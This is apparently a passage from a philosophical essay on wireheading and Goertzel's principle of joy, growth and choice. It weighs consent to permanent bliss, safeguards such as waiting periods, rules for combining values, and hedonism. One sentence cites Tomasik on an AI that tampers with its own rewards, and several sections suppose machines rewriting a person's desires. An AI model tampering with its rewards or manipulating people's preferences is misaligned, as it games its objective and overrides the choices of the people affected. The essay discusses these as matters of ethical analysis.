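### Bliss without a master

Nora will have no owner, nobody will profit from her labour, and nobody will beat her. Her case lacks much of what makes slavery horrible, so an argument against slave contracts may not apply to her.

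Mill's point about liberty applies fully, since Nora gives up all later use of her liberty. His point about evidence applies only in part. Her staying doesn't show whether she is content, but the machines could in principle examine her brain and confirm that she feels wonderful, while a slave's misery can go unnoticed or ignored. The machines would have to check for pleasure and not just craving, since researchers easily confused the two in the early electrode experiments.

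Sneddon thinks Mill and Dworkin misidentify what makes slavery wrong. For him, slavery is unjust because it treats equals unequally: owner and slave have the same capacity to direct a life, but only the owner has the right to use it. Someone who sells himself tries to give up that right while keeping the capacity it rests on, which Sneddon thinks is impossible. Nora would have no owner, so the complaint about unequal treatment loses much of its force. A more serious problem is that permanent ecstasy might destroy her capacity for reflection. She could then give up the right, because she would no longer have that capacity, and the argument would no longer protect her.

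Sneddon could reply with his distinction between shallow and deep autonomy. Shallow autonomy is acting on a desire one wants to have, as when someone wants coffee and is happy to want it. Deep autonomy is thinking about which desires are worth having and what kind of life is worth living. He holds that deep autonomy should take priority when the two conflict, which suggests protecting Nora's capacity for reflection against her own decision. But she may have exercised deep autonomy in reaching that decision, since she spent a year on it.

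Feinberg notes, following the philosopher John Hodson, that refusing to enforce a slave contract doesn't stop anyone from living as a slave in practice. The slave can obey for as long as he likes, but the law won't help to hold him if he changes his mind. Permanent bliss, by contrast, needs no court to enforce it, because the stimulation itself keeps Nora in that state. To protect her later liberty, someone would have to ban the procedure or intrude on it, and Mill's argument justifies only leaving a contract unenforced.

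In some ways her choice is closer to suicide, which also ends a person's choosing without giving her a master. Richard Doerflinger, whom Sneddon criticises, argued against assisted suicide on the ground that death ends freedom rather than expressing it. Anyone who blocks Nora solely to preserve her future choices has to make a similar objection to voluntary death. But the machines, like a slave-owner, do have power over her. They could turn her bliss into agony and she could do nothing about it. To trust them with that power, she needs better protection than their present good intentions.

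### Entry with no way back

Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg defends a choice, even an irreversible one, only if it is voluntary enough, and that the standard rises as the possible harm becomes graver and harder to undo. Coercion, factual mistakes, emotional turmoil, bad reasoning and haste all make a choice less voluntary. Permanent bliss cannot be undone, so Nora's choice should have to meet a very high standard of voluntariness.

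She may be unable to score that well. No description can tell her what maximal pleasure is like, so without a trial she would lack important information. But a trial week could damage her judgement by leaving her with an overwhelming desire to return, whether or not she had enjoyed it. A respecter could reasonably doubt whether any first choice of permanent bliss is both informed and free. He could say the same about having children, though, and few people conclude that others should prevent someone from having them.

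Arneson rejects Feinberg's view. He points out that a lucky person can have a splendid life without making very voluntary choices, and that bad luck can turn every voluntary choice someone makes into a disaster. He thinks coercion can sometimes improve a life. But whether Nora needs to be coerced away from the machine or towards it depends on whether bliss is good for her, which the value of choice doesn't determine.

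Feinberg gives the present self authority to make such choices, even though the later self might seem to deserve some protection. Arneson illustrates this with young people who choose to smoke although they know that older smokers tend to regret it. Nora's choice is easier to defend on this point than theirs, because the machines will keep her from having regrets.

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) offers a more favourable model of binding oneself. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. He gave up his freedom briefly, then got it back along with his ship and his plans. Nora's commitment protects no later plans, because she will have none. Her lock also seems to serve no purpose. If the bliss is as good as promised, she won't want to leave, and if it isn't, the lock will keep her in a state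 she never agreed to.

The economist Thomas Schelling gives a harsher example in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. Captain Ahab begged his men not to burn his wound with a hot iron, and they did it anyway. Schelling finds it hard to deny that Ahab, until the iron struck, understood the stakes better than anyone else. He compares such conflicts to two selves that take turns in command, as when someone can't get up for the alarm. People who override one self can usually hope the other will thank them. In permanent bliss the selves don't take turns, so the Nora who made the decision never returns to say whether it was right.

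### An exit nobody wants to use

The machines could install a door and promise that anyone who asks may leave. Under Feinberg's definition of freedom of action, the blissful minds would then be free to leave, because he counts an option as open if nothing in a person's circumstances prevents her from taking it, whether or not she wants to.

He also recognises another kind of freedom, the ability to choose as one wishes. An alcoholic lacks it when he wishes he could refuse a drink but finds himself accepting it. The alcoholic can still act as he chooses. Nora has no wish to leave that her craving could overpower, so by this test she is freer than the alcoholic, even though the machines control her much more than drink controls him.

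Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes how wants can go wrong by adjusting, without our noticing, to what we can get. It calls such wants adaptive preferences. The fox in the fable decides the grapes are sour because he can't reach them. Nora's contentment doesn't fit this description very well. She can reach the door, but the stimulation has removed her interest in it, and she knew beforehand that it would. Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with deliberate efforts to shape one's own desires, and Nora's choice looks like an extreme example of such an effort.

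Whether Nora chose wisely depends on whether we judge her choice by the values she had before the change or those she had after it. Tomasik (2014) suggests that people refuse the experience machine because, given their present values, they object to leaving their families uncared for and their work undone. Once connected, they wouldn't be troubled, because they would think all was well. He thinks an AI that tampers with its own rewards likewise judges a change by the values it will have afterwards, whereas an AI that leaves its rewards alone judges it by its current values. Nora approved of the change both before and after it. But someone the machines had forced in would also approve afterwards, so Nora's satisfaction inside is no evidence that she chose freely.

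A happily married woman may also have no desire to use her right to divorce, and nobody thinks this makes the right a sham. But if her husband turned cruel, she would notice and probably start to think about leaving. The option to leave bliss would be real in the same sense if the desire to leave would return when there was a good reason to. If the machines have removed that possibility, leaving is just another nominal option.

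### Desires rewritten before the choice

The machines might instead change what Nora wants before they make the offer. She would then consider it calmly, understand all the facts and accept without any pressure. Her reasoning would reveal nothing wrong, and her new values could be as stable as her old ones. An observer would have to know where her desires came from to tell this case from a free choice.

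Feinberg calls it obviously impermissible to manipulate someone without her consent in order to close her options. By that standard the machines acted wrongly, but this doesn't settle what to do with Nora now. She wants to enter, and blocking her overrides the only will she has. Changing her desires back without her consent would be manipulating her to enlarge her freedom. Feinberg considers this the most troublesome kind of case, and even here he puts a person's right to govern herself ahead of her future options. Someone who respects choice may therefore have no permissible way to undo the manipulation. Feinberg could reply that the rewritten desires were never hers, but the same reasoning casts doubt on desires that come from upbringing or advertising, so he would need to say how much interference is too much.

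The machines could instead leave Nora's brain alone and change her surroundings. If they closed the universities and let the concert halls decay, she might gradually stop caring about study and music, and then find bliss the most attractive option left. She might sincerely say that she had never much liked music. Her preference for bliss would be adaptive in Elster's sense.

### A population that enters one by one

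Her surroundings can also get worse without anyone plotting it. In a town of a thousand people, one person might enter permanent bliss each day, each by a free and well-informed choice. The first person leaves a town with an orchestra, a hospital and a football league. Someone who enters after two years leaves fewer than 300 people, who may have trouble keeping the hospital open. After 999 days one resident remains, and she must choose between bliss and never speaking to anyone again. Each departure makes life outside bliss a little worse for everyone who remains.

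A respecter of choice finds nothing to forbid, because nobody has a right to make her neighbours stay and play the cello. Mill would object to some of the departures. He thinks a person who has led others to build their plans on her conduct, or who has brought children into the world, takes on obligations that she can't ignore, though other obligations may outweigh them. This protects a small child whose parents are thinking of entering together, but it does much less for the last resident, because nobody promised that resident anything.

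Goertzel's private video-game worlds are a future of this kind. He used them to object to Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism, his name for the principle that puts choice first and uses joy and growth to settle conflicts. Once every mind lives alone in its own simulation, no conflicts remain, and the minds may refuse every opportunity for growth "unto eternity".

But each of these minds has only used his permission to choose stagnation. He could consistently welcome the permission and dislike a universe in which everyone uses it, as someone might defend the right to emigrate and still regret an empty country. If growth is to count for anything here, though, it must sometimes be a reason to stop a mind from retiring, or at least to make retiring harder. Whether a mind may retire then depends on how many others already have, and he might stop the last one even though it has the best reasons of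 all to enter.

Goertzel's objection is also weaker when bliss replaces the games, because he worried that the players might make themselves unhappy, and stimulated minds can't be unhappy. He would still object to the lack of growth, unless the register supplies it. In other respects the games are the better future, since a player makes decisions that affect the next hour.

Elsewhere in the essay he is more permissive about collective decisions. In a passage he describes as intentionally outrageous, he says that if a species wanted to end its own existence because something better could use its matter and energy, it would be compassionate to let it. This does not necessarily justify letting a species choose permanent bliss, even though bliss is less drastic than extinction, because the blissful species would keep using resources that its extinction would free for new growth.

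Goertzel's rule for conflicts raises a more serious worry, because it favours the being whose choice would add more happiness and growth. If Nora wants to enter and her brother wants her to stay, entering would bring more happiness but staying would bring more growth, so the rule can't settle the conflict without weights for the two. Now suppose that Nora wants to stay out and a superintelligent machine wants her in. The machine is presumably a being with a will, and its choice would add both her bliss and the register it will build with the resources she no longer uses. Her refusal still counts for something in the total, but the rule favours the machine. A principle that he extended to protect individuals could therefore put Nora into permanent bliss against her will.

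### Waiting periods, reviews and exits

A respecter can accept some safeguards without becoming a strong paternalist. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* distinguishes strong paternalism, which may interfere even with fully voluntary decisions, from a weak form that interferes only when something has impaired the decision, and finds that Mill favoured a degree of the weak form. According to *Mill versus Paternalism*, Feinberg also allows the state to step in temporarily to find out whether a choice is voluntary. That is a good argument for a cooling-off period. A year's delay is short compared with a permanent commitment, and it would catch people who apply while drunk, grieving or in love with someone who has just entered.

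But a waiting period can't detect stable desires that the machines have planted, and it doesn't help people who would change their minds only after entering. Periodic sober review might help those people. Every ten years, for example, the machines would stop the stimulation, restore each person's earlier capacity to judge, and ask whether they wanted to return to the bliss.

A mind under review has just lost the greatest pleasure it can feel, so at first it would be in no state to judge and would probably agree to go back just to end the loss. It would need months outside, perhaps a year, before its answer meant much, far longer than the ten minutes or ten hours that users spend outside Nozick's tank. The interruption might also be very unpleasant, and a respecter could object to imposing it on someone who had asked never to be woken. The machines could avoid this objection by making agreement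 to reviews a condition of entry.

Periodic sober years will not satisfy promoters. If Nora has one sober year after every ten years of bliss, with ten real options each time, she gets four sober years in the remaining 45. If she always returns to bliss, her total rises from 50 to 90, still far below 500.

A guaranteed exit has some value even if nobody uses it. Sneddon says there is something deeply respectful about freeing a slave on his deathbed, when he can do almost nothing with his freedom, because it recognises that his life was his own. But anyone who leaves also needs somewhere to return to. If the whole town has entered, someone must keep a hospital and an orchestra going for those who might return, and if nobody is left to do it, the machines would have to rebuild the town for each person who does. The machines would also have to let the desire to leave come back when there was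 reason for it.

Mill reports the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that engagements involving personal relations or services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time. This suggests a simpler arrangement for bliss, in which the stimulation ends on a fixed date and resumes only if the person, once sober, asks for more. People would then leave without having to want to, which solves the main problem with the unused door. Anyone who went back would have had other lives open to them, so their choice would also provide the evidence that Mill said a slave's staying can't.

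Goertzel's definition of choice neither requires these arrangements nor rules them out. If the machines adopted them all, and nearly everyone still returned to bliss each time after a year among good friends and real work, a respecter of choice would have no complaint left. A critic who still found the future appalling would have to object to something other than a lack of choice.

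## Adding the three values up, or requiring them together

Whether a trace of growth and choice is enough depends on how the three values combine. Goertzel proposed a weighted average, and he expected the values to conflict and need moderating. He thought this complexity might make the principle more "subtle, intricate and fascinating". But he never specified the exact rule, and different rules lead to very different futures.

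### One hundred units to spend

Suppose the machines have 100 units of resources. Each unit yields 10 units of joy, 1 of growth or 1 of choice. Joy takes fewer resources because the machines can produce it directly. The three values have equal weight.

The simplest rule is to add the three amounts. Putting all resources into joy gives a total of 1,000, while an even split gives about 333 + 33 + 33, or 400. Moving one unit of resources from joy to growth takes 10 from the total and adds 1, so the machines produce only joy, and the result is again the universal orgasm.

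Changing the weights doesn't help much, because no choice of weights makes a mixture of joy and growth the single best option. If growth counts nine times as much as joy, the machines still produce only joy. If it counts eleven times as much, they produce only growth. At exactly ten times, any mixture scores the same as joy or growth alone. The result also depends on the units. Nobody knows how much joy equals one unit of growth, and if the unit of joy were ten times as large, joy would lose its advantage.

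A mixture can score higher than joy alone if each additional unit of a value adds less than the one before. The philosopher Brad Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, argues that an achievement benefits a life with no other achievements more than it benefits a life already full of them. One way to model this is to add the square roots of the three amounts. The machines then do best by spending about 83 units on joy and 8 on each of the other two values, for a total of 34.6, compared with 31.6 for joy alone.

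However, 120 units put entirely into joy would also give 34.6, so enough extra joy can still make up for having no growth or choice. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, makes a similar point about theories that give more weight to whichever good a life has less of. Under these theories, a life with immense pleasure and nothing else could in principle still count as ideal.

A minimum prevents this. If the machines must provide at least 5 of growth and 5 of choice, they use 10 units on those and the other 90 on joy. This is the counterexample, in which the register supplies the growth, the menu supplies the choice, and stimulation supplies the joy. Raising each minimum to 20 leaves 600 of joy and makes the register bigger and the menu longer.

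If the minimum applies to the total over all time, the machines can meet it by waiting. A register that adds one unit of growth per century reaches 5 after 500 years. A minimum for growth would therefore have to be a rate, such as a set amount per year. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, gives a similar reason for not just adding up the good things in a life. He compares fifty excellent years with an indefinitely long life in which every day is barely worth living. If each day adds a little, the long life eventually has the higher total, but Parfit doesn't believe it is the better life.

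Multiplying the three amounts is more demanding. Joy alone scores 1,000 × 0 × 0, or zero. The future with the minimum of 5 scores 900 × 5 × 5, or 22,500. Spending a third of the resources on each value scores highest, at about 370,000. This would still be the best option if the same resources produced a hundred times as much joy, because every option's score would rise by the same factor. For the same reason, we can compare options without knowing how many units of joy equal one of growth.

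An even stricter rule would maximise whichever of the three amounts is smallest. The machines would then devote less than 5 units to joy, because joy takes so little to produce.

| Rule | Resources spent on joy, growth, choice | Joy, growth, choice obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Add the amounts | 100, 0, 0 | 1,000, 0, 0 |
| Add their square roots | 83.3, 8.3, 8.3 | 833, 8.3, 8.3 |
| Minimum of 5 for growth and choice | 90, 5, 5 | 900, 5, 5 |
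| Multiply the amounts | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 333, 33.3, 33.3 |
| Maximise the smallest amount | 4.8, 47.6, 47.6 | 47.6, 47.6, 47.6 |

### Better formulas and bad measures

The last two rules require much more than token amounts of growth and choice, but they don't affect which kinds the machines provide. One unit of resources might produce 1 unit of growth if the machines use it for counting, but only 0.2 if they use it for mathematics, which needs minds, teachers and many failed attempts. Likewise, it might produce 1 unit of choice if the choice is among bliss settings, but only 0.2 if it is among real lives, since someone has to build the ships and monasteries.

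With mathematics and real lives, an even split of resources scores 333 × 6.7 × 6.7, or about 15,000. With counting and bliss settings, it scores about 370,000, 25 times as much. Machines that maximise the product therefore build a huge register and a huge menu. They spend two thirds of their resources on things nobody needs, which is arguably worse than spending 10 per cent on them.

No other formula for combining the three numbers would solve this problem. If replacing mathematics with counting raises the number for growth and leaves the other two unchanged, every formula that gives credit for more growth will favour the replacement. A minimum also favours counting, because 5 of growth takes 5 units as counting and 25 as mathematics, and the machines can use the other 20 for joy. Even if both took the same number of units, the three numbers would be the same in both cases, so the formula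 couldn't favour mathematics.

A better measure would score counting and bliss settings at zero. The product would then lead the machines to produce mathematics and real lives. But the plain sum would still lead them to produce only joy, since raising the total that way takes the fewest resources. Goertzel therefore needs both a better measure and a rule other than the plain sum.

Goertzel might object to having a formula at all. In 2021 he wrote that no single number, or list of numbers, can measure intelligence, although one can measure the joy, growth and choice of an intelligent system separately. He could say something similar about the value of a future. But machines with 100 units of resources have to use them, and any use will give up some of one value for some of another.

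### Joy and growth in the same mind

These rules use totals for the whole universe. If one mind has 10 units of joy and no growth, and another has 10 units of growth and no joy, multiplying the totals gives 100, although neither mind has both. Multiplying within each mind first gives zero for each. This method excludes the separate version of the counterexample, because its register adds nothing to any mind's own growth.

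The noticed version might still pass, because each mind has both bliss and a little growth, even though the two are unconnected. Hurka imagines a similar case, in which someone gets a pleasant massage while reading poetry without enjoying it.

A defender of the three values could therefore require them to be connected, so that minds take joy in growth they have chosen. This is stricter than requiring a large amount of each value, and several philosophers have defended something like it.

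Their theories rely on what G. E. Moore called the principle of organic unities, which holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values its parts would have on their own. For example, pleasure alone and unenjoyed mathematics might each be worth 1, while pleasure in mathematics is worth 10, so adding the parts would miss most of the value. *Moore in the Middle* (2003) quotes a description of the principle as "a new and striking way of stating a very old truth".

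Parfit answers an argument for hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for people. Hedonists ask whether knowledge would be good for someone who didn't enjoy it and had no wish for it to continue. Many people say no, and hedonists conclude that all the value was in the enjoyment. Parfit points out that this follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Perhaps knowledge and enjoyment each have little or no value alone, but a great deal together. He suggests that what is good for people might be to have knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them. He finds this promising but doesn't commit himself to it.

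The suggestion suits Goertzel well because it explains what the universal orgasm lacks without denying that joy matters, and why growth that nobody enjoys seems pointless.

Shelly Kagan (2009), in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, explores the related view that people are well off when their lives contain objective goods and they take pleasure in having them. According to *Hybrid Theories*, Christopher Woodard's survey of such views, Kagan also asks whether the good has to cause the enjoyment, and in what way. The good and the enjoyment can come at different times. Woodard quotes Robert Adams's example of a woman who swims the English Channel. She may be cold, tired and anxious for most of the crossing and still savour the achievement later. Much growth is like this, so a requirement that joy be connected to growth shouldn't demand joy at every moment.

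Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, applies a similar structure to meaning. On her fitting fulfilment view, meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". People must love something worthy of love and engage with it actively, for example by creating or protecting it. Happily doing crossword puzzles all day does not make a life meaningful, even though each puzzle is new. Wolf treats meaning as separate from happiness and morality, so on her view a life without it could still be good in other ways.

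### Is pleasure worth nothing by itself?

The main objection to these theories is that pleasure and worthwhile activity each seem to be worth something without the other. Hooker imagines a man, Ajay, who discovers a drink that he savours every night before bed. The drink has nothing to do with Ajay's projects, but it still seems to make his life slightly better. Hooker thinks that goods a person doesn't enjoy can also make her life better. For example, she might resent a relationship for years and then realise that it had been good for her all along.

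A defender can accept this and hold a more moderate view. Woodard describes a theory in which enjoying something worthless still has some value, but the same enjoyment has more value when its object is better. This seems more plausible to me than saying Ajay's drink is worth nothing. But the theory also gives some value to stimulated bliss in all three versions of the counterexample, and the machines can produce vast amounts of that bliss.

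Hooker mentions the possibility that no amount of passive pleasure is worth choosing over a significant amount of the other goods. The machines' extra bliss could then no longer justify abandoning mathematics, but someone would have to decide how much mathematics is significant. If that amount were small, the result would be much the same as setting a minimum.

According to Woodard, Kagan has a different reply, suggesting that all sensory pleasure might be enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body. If so, Ajay's drink is not a counterexample, because he is enjoying something good. A defender of wireheading could say the same about stimulated bliss. But the pleasure of a drink depends on a body that works properly, whereas the machines could produce bliss in a body that barely worked. And even if the bliss were enjoyment of something good, that thing would not be growth.

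Chris Heathwood, whom Woodard quotes, raises another objection. A theory might rank Miles Davis's music as much more worthy of enjoyment than Madonna's, while a friend would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert and only mildly pleased at a Davis concert. If the theory multiplies enjoyment by worth, it might give Madonna 9 × 1 and Davis 2 × 5, and so recommend Davis. But most people who wanted to give the friend a good evening would buy tickets for Madonna. Woodard replies that other theories of this kind give enjoyment priority and avoid this result. Such a theory would also have to take seriously a mind's ecstasy at the next number.

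### Applying the requirement to the three versions

The separate version clearly fails the connection requirement. No mind can take joy in a register it has never heard of.

The noticed version probably fails too, because the mind doesn't take pleasure in the numbers. But a mind in constant bliss might grow fond of whatever it keeps seeing, as people grow fond of a song they heard on a happy holiday, and then it would take some pleasure in them. Asking Kagan's question about causes helps here, because the growth still wouldn't have produced the bliss.

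The enjoyed version passes both tests, since the minds delight in the numbers and the numbers cause that delight. Wolf would object that the minds only watch, but the machines could have each mind add the next number itself and help maintain the register.

Requiring that minds choose their growth excludes some cases. On Hooker's account of autonomy, a person whose value judgements are under someone else's control isn't autonomous. If the machines rebuilt Nora to love counting and then asked whether she wanted to count, a yes wouldn't mean she had chosen her growth. But if she gave informed consent before the change, she would be taking joy in growth she had chosen, which would meet the requirement, provided that counting is growth at all.

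To exclude Nora's case, a defender has to say that counting doesn't merit such delight. Hurka says this about a similar case, in which someone enjoys counting blades of grass. He thinks the pleasure doesn't fit its object, so combining it with the activity adds no value. Wolf thinks people can give something more energy or attention than it merits. On her view, an eternity of pleasure in counting would be absurd, even if a few minutes of it might be harmless.

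Asking what a well-informed person would prefer may not remove the need for this judgement. Parfit tests the idea with his version of Rawls's grass-counter, a man who knows that he could achieve great and useful results in applied mathematics but still prefers to count grass. If his informed preference determines which life is better for him, counting grass could be the better life. Parfit notes that Henry Sidgwick faced the same difficulty and concluded that a person's desires must also be in harmony with reason, which brings back a judgement of value.

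In his discussion of addiction, Parfit imagines giving someone an endless supply of a drug that causes an extremely strong desire for another dose every morning. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. The addict satisfies a powerful desire every day, so a theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the drug has made his life better. Parfit avoids this conclusion by asking what the addict prefers for his life as a whole. The addict didn't want to become addicted, and he always regrets it. This test works for the drug but not for Nora, who wanted the change and has no regrets.

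Some philosophers would say we don't need to make any judgement about counting. According to *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, the things people take pleasure in are good for them, so owning a cat is good for someone who enjoys it. On that view, the next number is good for a mind that delights in it. The defender who wants to exclude the register has to reject this view, even though it is appealing in the case of the cat.

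If the defender does accept a judgement about what merits delight, the rule of combination may matter less. Hurka argues that whether a pleasure fits its object is objective and doesn't depend on any further attitude of the person who feels it. Once fitting pleasure counts as a good in its own right, he thinks, the value of these wholes may be just the sum of their parts' values. The machines could then go back to adding, with a high score for delight in mathematics and a low one for delight in counting. But if plain stimulated pleasure still scored 10 per unit of resources, they would again put all 100 units into it, unless delight in mathematics scored more than 10 per unit.

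## Whether the resulting future is bad

If nothing matters except how life feels, the machines should put all 100 units of resources into bliss, and the future in the counterexample is close to the best one possible. Every mind feels as good as it can, nobody suffers, and nothing threatens the bliss. A hedonist would therefore reject the fourth premise, that this future is bad or far worse than others within reach.

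On this view the menu does no harm. The register wastes a little memory that the machines could have used to produce more bliss.

### The case for bliss

The essay *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* concludes that pleasure is goodness. It starts from the claim that all pleasures make a person feel better, other things being equal, and adds that how good an experience feels varies on a continuous scale, much as the goodness of events does. This resemblance alone proves little, since temperature also varies on a continuous scale. But someone in great pleasure seems to know directly that the feeling is good, and nobody knows in quite the same way that mathematics is good.

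Hedonists can also point to the harm people have done by valuing things other than happiness. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky concedes that moralists have often gone wrong in this way, for instance with laws against oral sex. He replies that they were wrong about those particular things, which doesn't show that every value reduces to happiness.

The critic faces a harder challenge in saying who is worse off. No mind in the counterexample is bored or lonely, and none wants anything it lacks. If a good future needs discoveries as well as bliss, their absence is a loss that no inhabitant could notice. The critic can accept this and point to a woman whose husband deceives her perfectly all her life. She never notices a loss, but many people think she has suffered one. That example relies on deception, though, which the counterexample doesn't contain, so it shows that some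 unnoticed losses count but not that this one does.

### The eternal orgasm on the SL4 list

The defender of bliss in Goertzel's 2004 essay is Metaqualia, whose "eternal orgasm" didn't appeal to Goertzel. He cites a series of Metaqualia's emails to the SL4 list and presents Metaqualia as less concerned than others with the future of human life.

Goertzel's email *ethics, joyous growth, etc* (2004), sent to the list about two weeks before the date on the essay, suggests how the idea arose. In it, he attributes the principle "abundance of positive qualia" to someone called Curzio, where qualia are the felt qualities of experience. He objects that the principle has obvious problems and asks whether its ideal universe is "a single, mindless, endless orgasm". He doesn't say whether Curzio was Metaqualia.

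In the email, Goertzel uses the orgasm as an objection to a principle and doesn't attribute it to anyone as a proposal. A believer in positive qualia could accept that outcome, as Metaqualia apparently did, but doesn't have to. Many minds enjoying music, friendship and thought could also provide an abundance of good experience. The orgasm follows from the principle only if it produces more good experience than those minds would from the same resources.

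Goertzel's solution in the email was to ask for more positive experience and more growth "in the sentient and unsentient parts of the world". The register is an unsentient part of the world, so it counts as progress under this wording, while a hedonist thinks it adds no value.

### Bliss that varies

Even some enthusiasts for engineered happiness don't want it to be uniform. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, the philosopher David Pearce discusses "utilitronium", matter and energy optimised for raw bliss and presumably uniform. In a utilitronium shockwave, self-copying probes would spread it across the galaxy and beyond at close to the speed of light. Pearce thinks classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, seem committed to working for this. They can't dismiss it as thousands of years away, because they have no ethical reason to count future happiness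 for less.

He prefers "gradients of intelligent bliss", in which minds always feel wonderful but feel better at some times than others. Even their low points could be better than the best moments of human lives today. His main reasons are practical. Intelligence depends on responding to good and bad signals, and a reward that never changes carries no signal. Orgasmic bliss isn't about anything, so he expects selection to work against creatures that enjoy it all day. Minds whose bliss varies could look after themselves and their surroundings indefinitely.

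None of this applies when machines take care of all the minds' needs and nothing competes with the minds. Pearce also thinks gradients seem to preserve a person's values, memories and identity, but he leaves open whether that continuity is real or matters ethically.

On his website, HedWeb, David Pearce distinguishes being blissful from being "blissed out". He says he would want his death or misfortune to diminish his friends' well-being, though he doubts that he is entitled to want them to suffer. A dip in their happiness might be useful, but that hardly seems to be why he wants it. He seems to want their happiness to depend partly on what happens to him, which uniform bliss would prevent.

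*Wireheading Done Right*, an essay by Andrés Gómez Emilsson, defends a bliss that never stops but keeps changing form. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast, which can come from stimulants or exercise; slow, which can come from opioids or a hug; and spiritual, which can come from meditation or psychedelics. He would redesign the brain so that enjoying one kind temporarily weakened the response to it and made another kind easier to reach. His fictional wireheads, Link and Leona, are energetic in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and blissfully relaxed at night.

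Gómez Emilsson worries that people with only one kind of euphoria would get stuck, like methamphetamine users who repeat the same pleasant task for tens of hours. He also thinks they would lose out to "pure replicators", minds that don't care how anyone feels and put everything into surviving and reproducing. Blissful explorers could compete if other people would pay to learn about the states of consciousness they discovered. In the counterexample, though, nobody has a job or faces competitors.

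One of his reasons still applies. He wants minds to be free to explore states of consciousness, partly so that each can experience the ones it judges most valuable. The machines are supposed to give every mind the greatest pleasure it can feel, but if they stopped exploring too soon, the pleasure they provide may be much less than that. This is a good reason to keep looking, but only until the search is complete. Like most of Pearce's reasons, it makes variety a means to something else. A hedonist could accept everything both of them say about variety and still see nothing wrong with uniform bliss once it was secure and really was the maximum.

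### Molluscs and oysters

Philosophers who reject this conclusion often compare a life of mere pleasure to that of a very simple animal. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would like to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would need nothing else. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without memory, knowledge, true judgement or the ability to calculate. Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself, remember having done so, or be able to predict that he would again. Socrates calls this the life of a mollusc, and Protarchus has no answer. They then agree that a life of intelligence without any pleasure isn't worth choosing either.

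J. M. E. McTaggart, in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927), compared a million years of knowledge, virtue, love and intense pleasure with an oyster-like life that has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. Each hour of the oyster-like life is still worth something, so if it lasts long enough, its total value will be greater than that of the million years. McTaggart expected some moralists to find this repugnant, but he saw no reason to think they would be right.

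In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), Roger Crisp imagines a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers it the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes, while Haydn will still die at 77.

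These lives differ from the counterexample in several ways.

| Life | Pleasure | Length | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato's mollusc | The greatest | A lifetime | Memory, knowledge, true judgement, calculation |
| McTaggart's oyster-like life | Barely more than the pain | As long as it takes | Virtue, love and most of consciousness |
| Crisp's oyster | Mild | As long as the soul likes | Almost everything except the pleasure |
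| A mind in the counterexample | The greatest | Endless | Activity and serious choices, perhaps thought |

It matters that the oyster's pleasures are faint. Suppose Haydn averages 1,000 units of pleasure a year, or 77,000 in his lifetime, and the oyster gets one unit a year. The oyster would need 77,000 years to match him. A mind whose bliss is a thousand times as intense as Haydn's average happiness would pass his lifetime total in about 28 days. Someone may refuse the oyster's life because they think faint pleasures never add up to much, but that reason doesn't apply to the greatest pleasure possible.

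If the bliss lasted only 77 years, as long as Haydn lived, a soul that still preferred Haydn's life would not be reacting to the thought of eternity. People may also judge very long bliss to be worse than it is, because they imagine a monotony that the machines prevent anyone from feeling.

The closest comparison for the missing faculties is Plato's mollusc. A hedonist can accept part of Socrates' argument, since remembering and looking forward to pleasures are themselves pleasant. The machines could also restore every faculty that Socrates removes in his example, so that each mind could know it was in bliss, remember yesterday's bliss and calculate that tomorrow's would be just as good. It would no longer fit Socrates' description of a mollusc, but it would use its intelligence only to confirm that all was well. Anyone who still finds this life poor must care about what minds do with their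 faculties as well as whether they have them.

Mill held that pleasures differ in quality, and that people who know both higher and lower pleasures prefer the ones that use their higher faculties. A hedonist who follows Mill could therefore agree that the blissful minds are missing the best pleasures. But the argument depends on what people who have experienced both prefer, and someone who had tried both mathematics and maximal bliss might well choose the bliss.

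### Can anyone judge such a life?

Apart from any attachment people have to the life they know, their judgements about these lives are open to doubt because the lives are so hard to imagine. Nobody has felt anything like maximal bliss, and people who try to imagine it may just picture someone lying still with a vacant smile. A billion years also feels no longer than a million when people imagine it. A fairer test compares two futures with the same bliss, only one of which also contains friendship and discovery. Any failure to appreciate the bliss then affects judgements of both futures equally.

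Pearce says the prospect of utilitronium appeals to almost no one, perhaps because people expect to lose their sense of self in it. Yet he points out that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long, or that they lost their sense of identity during it. He asks whether anyone would, or should, want a far more intense ecstasy to stop. The orgasm example shows that losing one's sense of self for a while needn't be unpleasant. But people want a longer orgasm as part of a life that contains other things, and someone in the middle of one can't easily compare it with those things.

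Evolution may also have biased people against idle bliss. People who were content to lie still would have left few descendants, so we would probably dislike the idea of such a life whether or not it was bad. But evolution also explains why people are attracted to pleasure, since pleasure rewarded eating and sex. If an evolutionary origin discredits the dislike, it discredits the attraction too. A hedonist can answer that people learn that pleasure is good by feeling it, not by relying on instinct. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that pleasure is good, but feeling pleasure can't show that nothing else is good.

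### Bad in itself, or a waste

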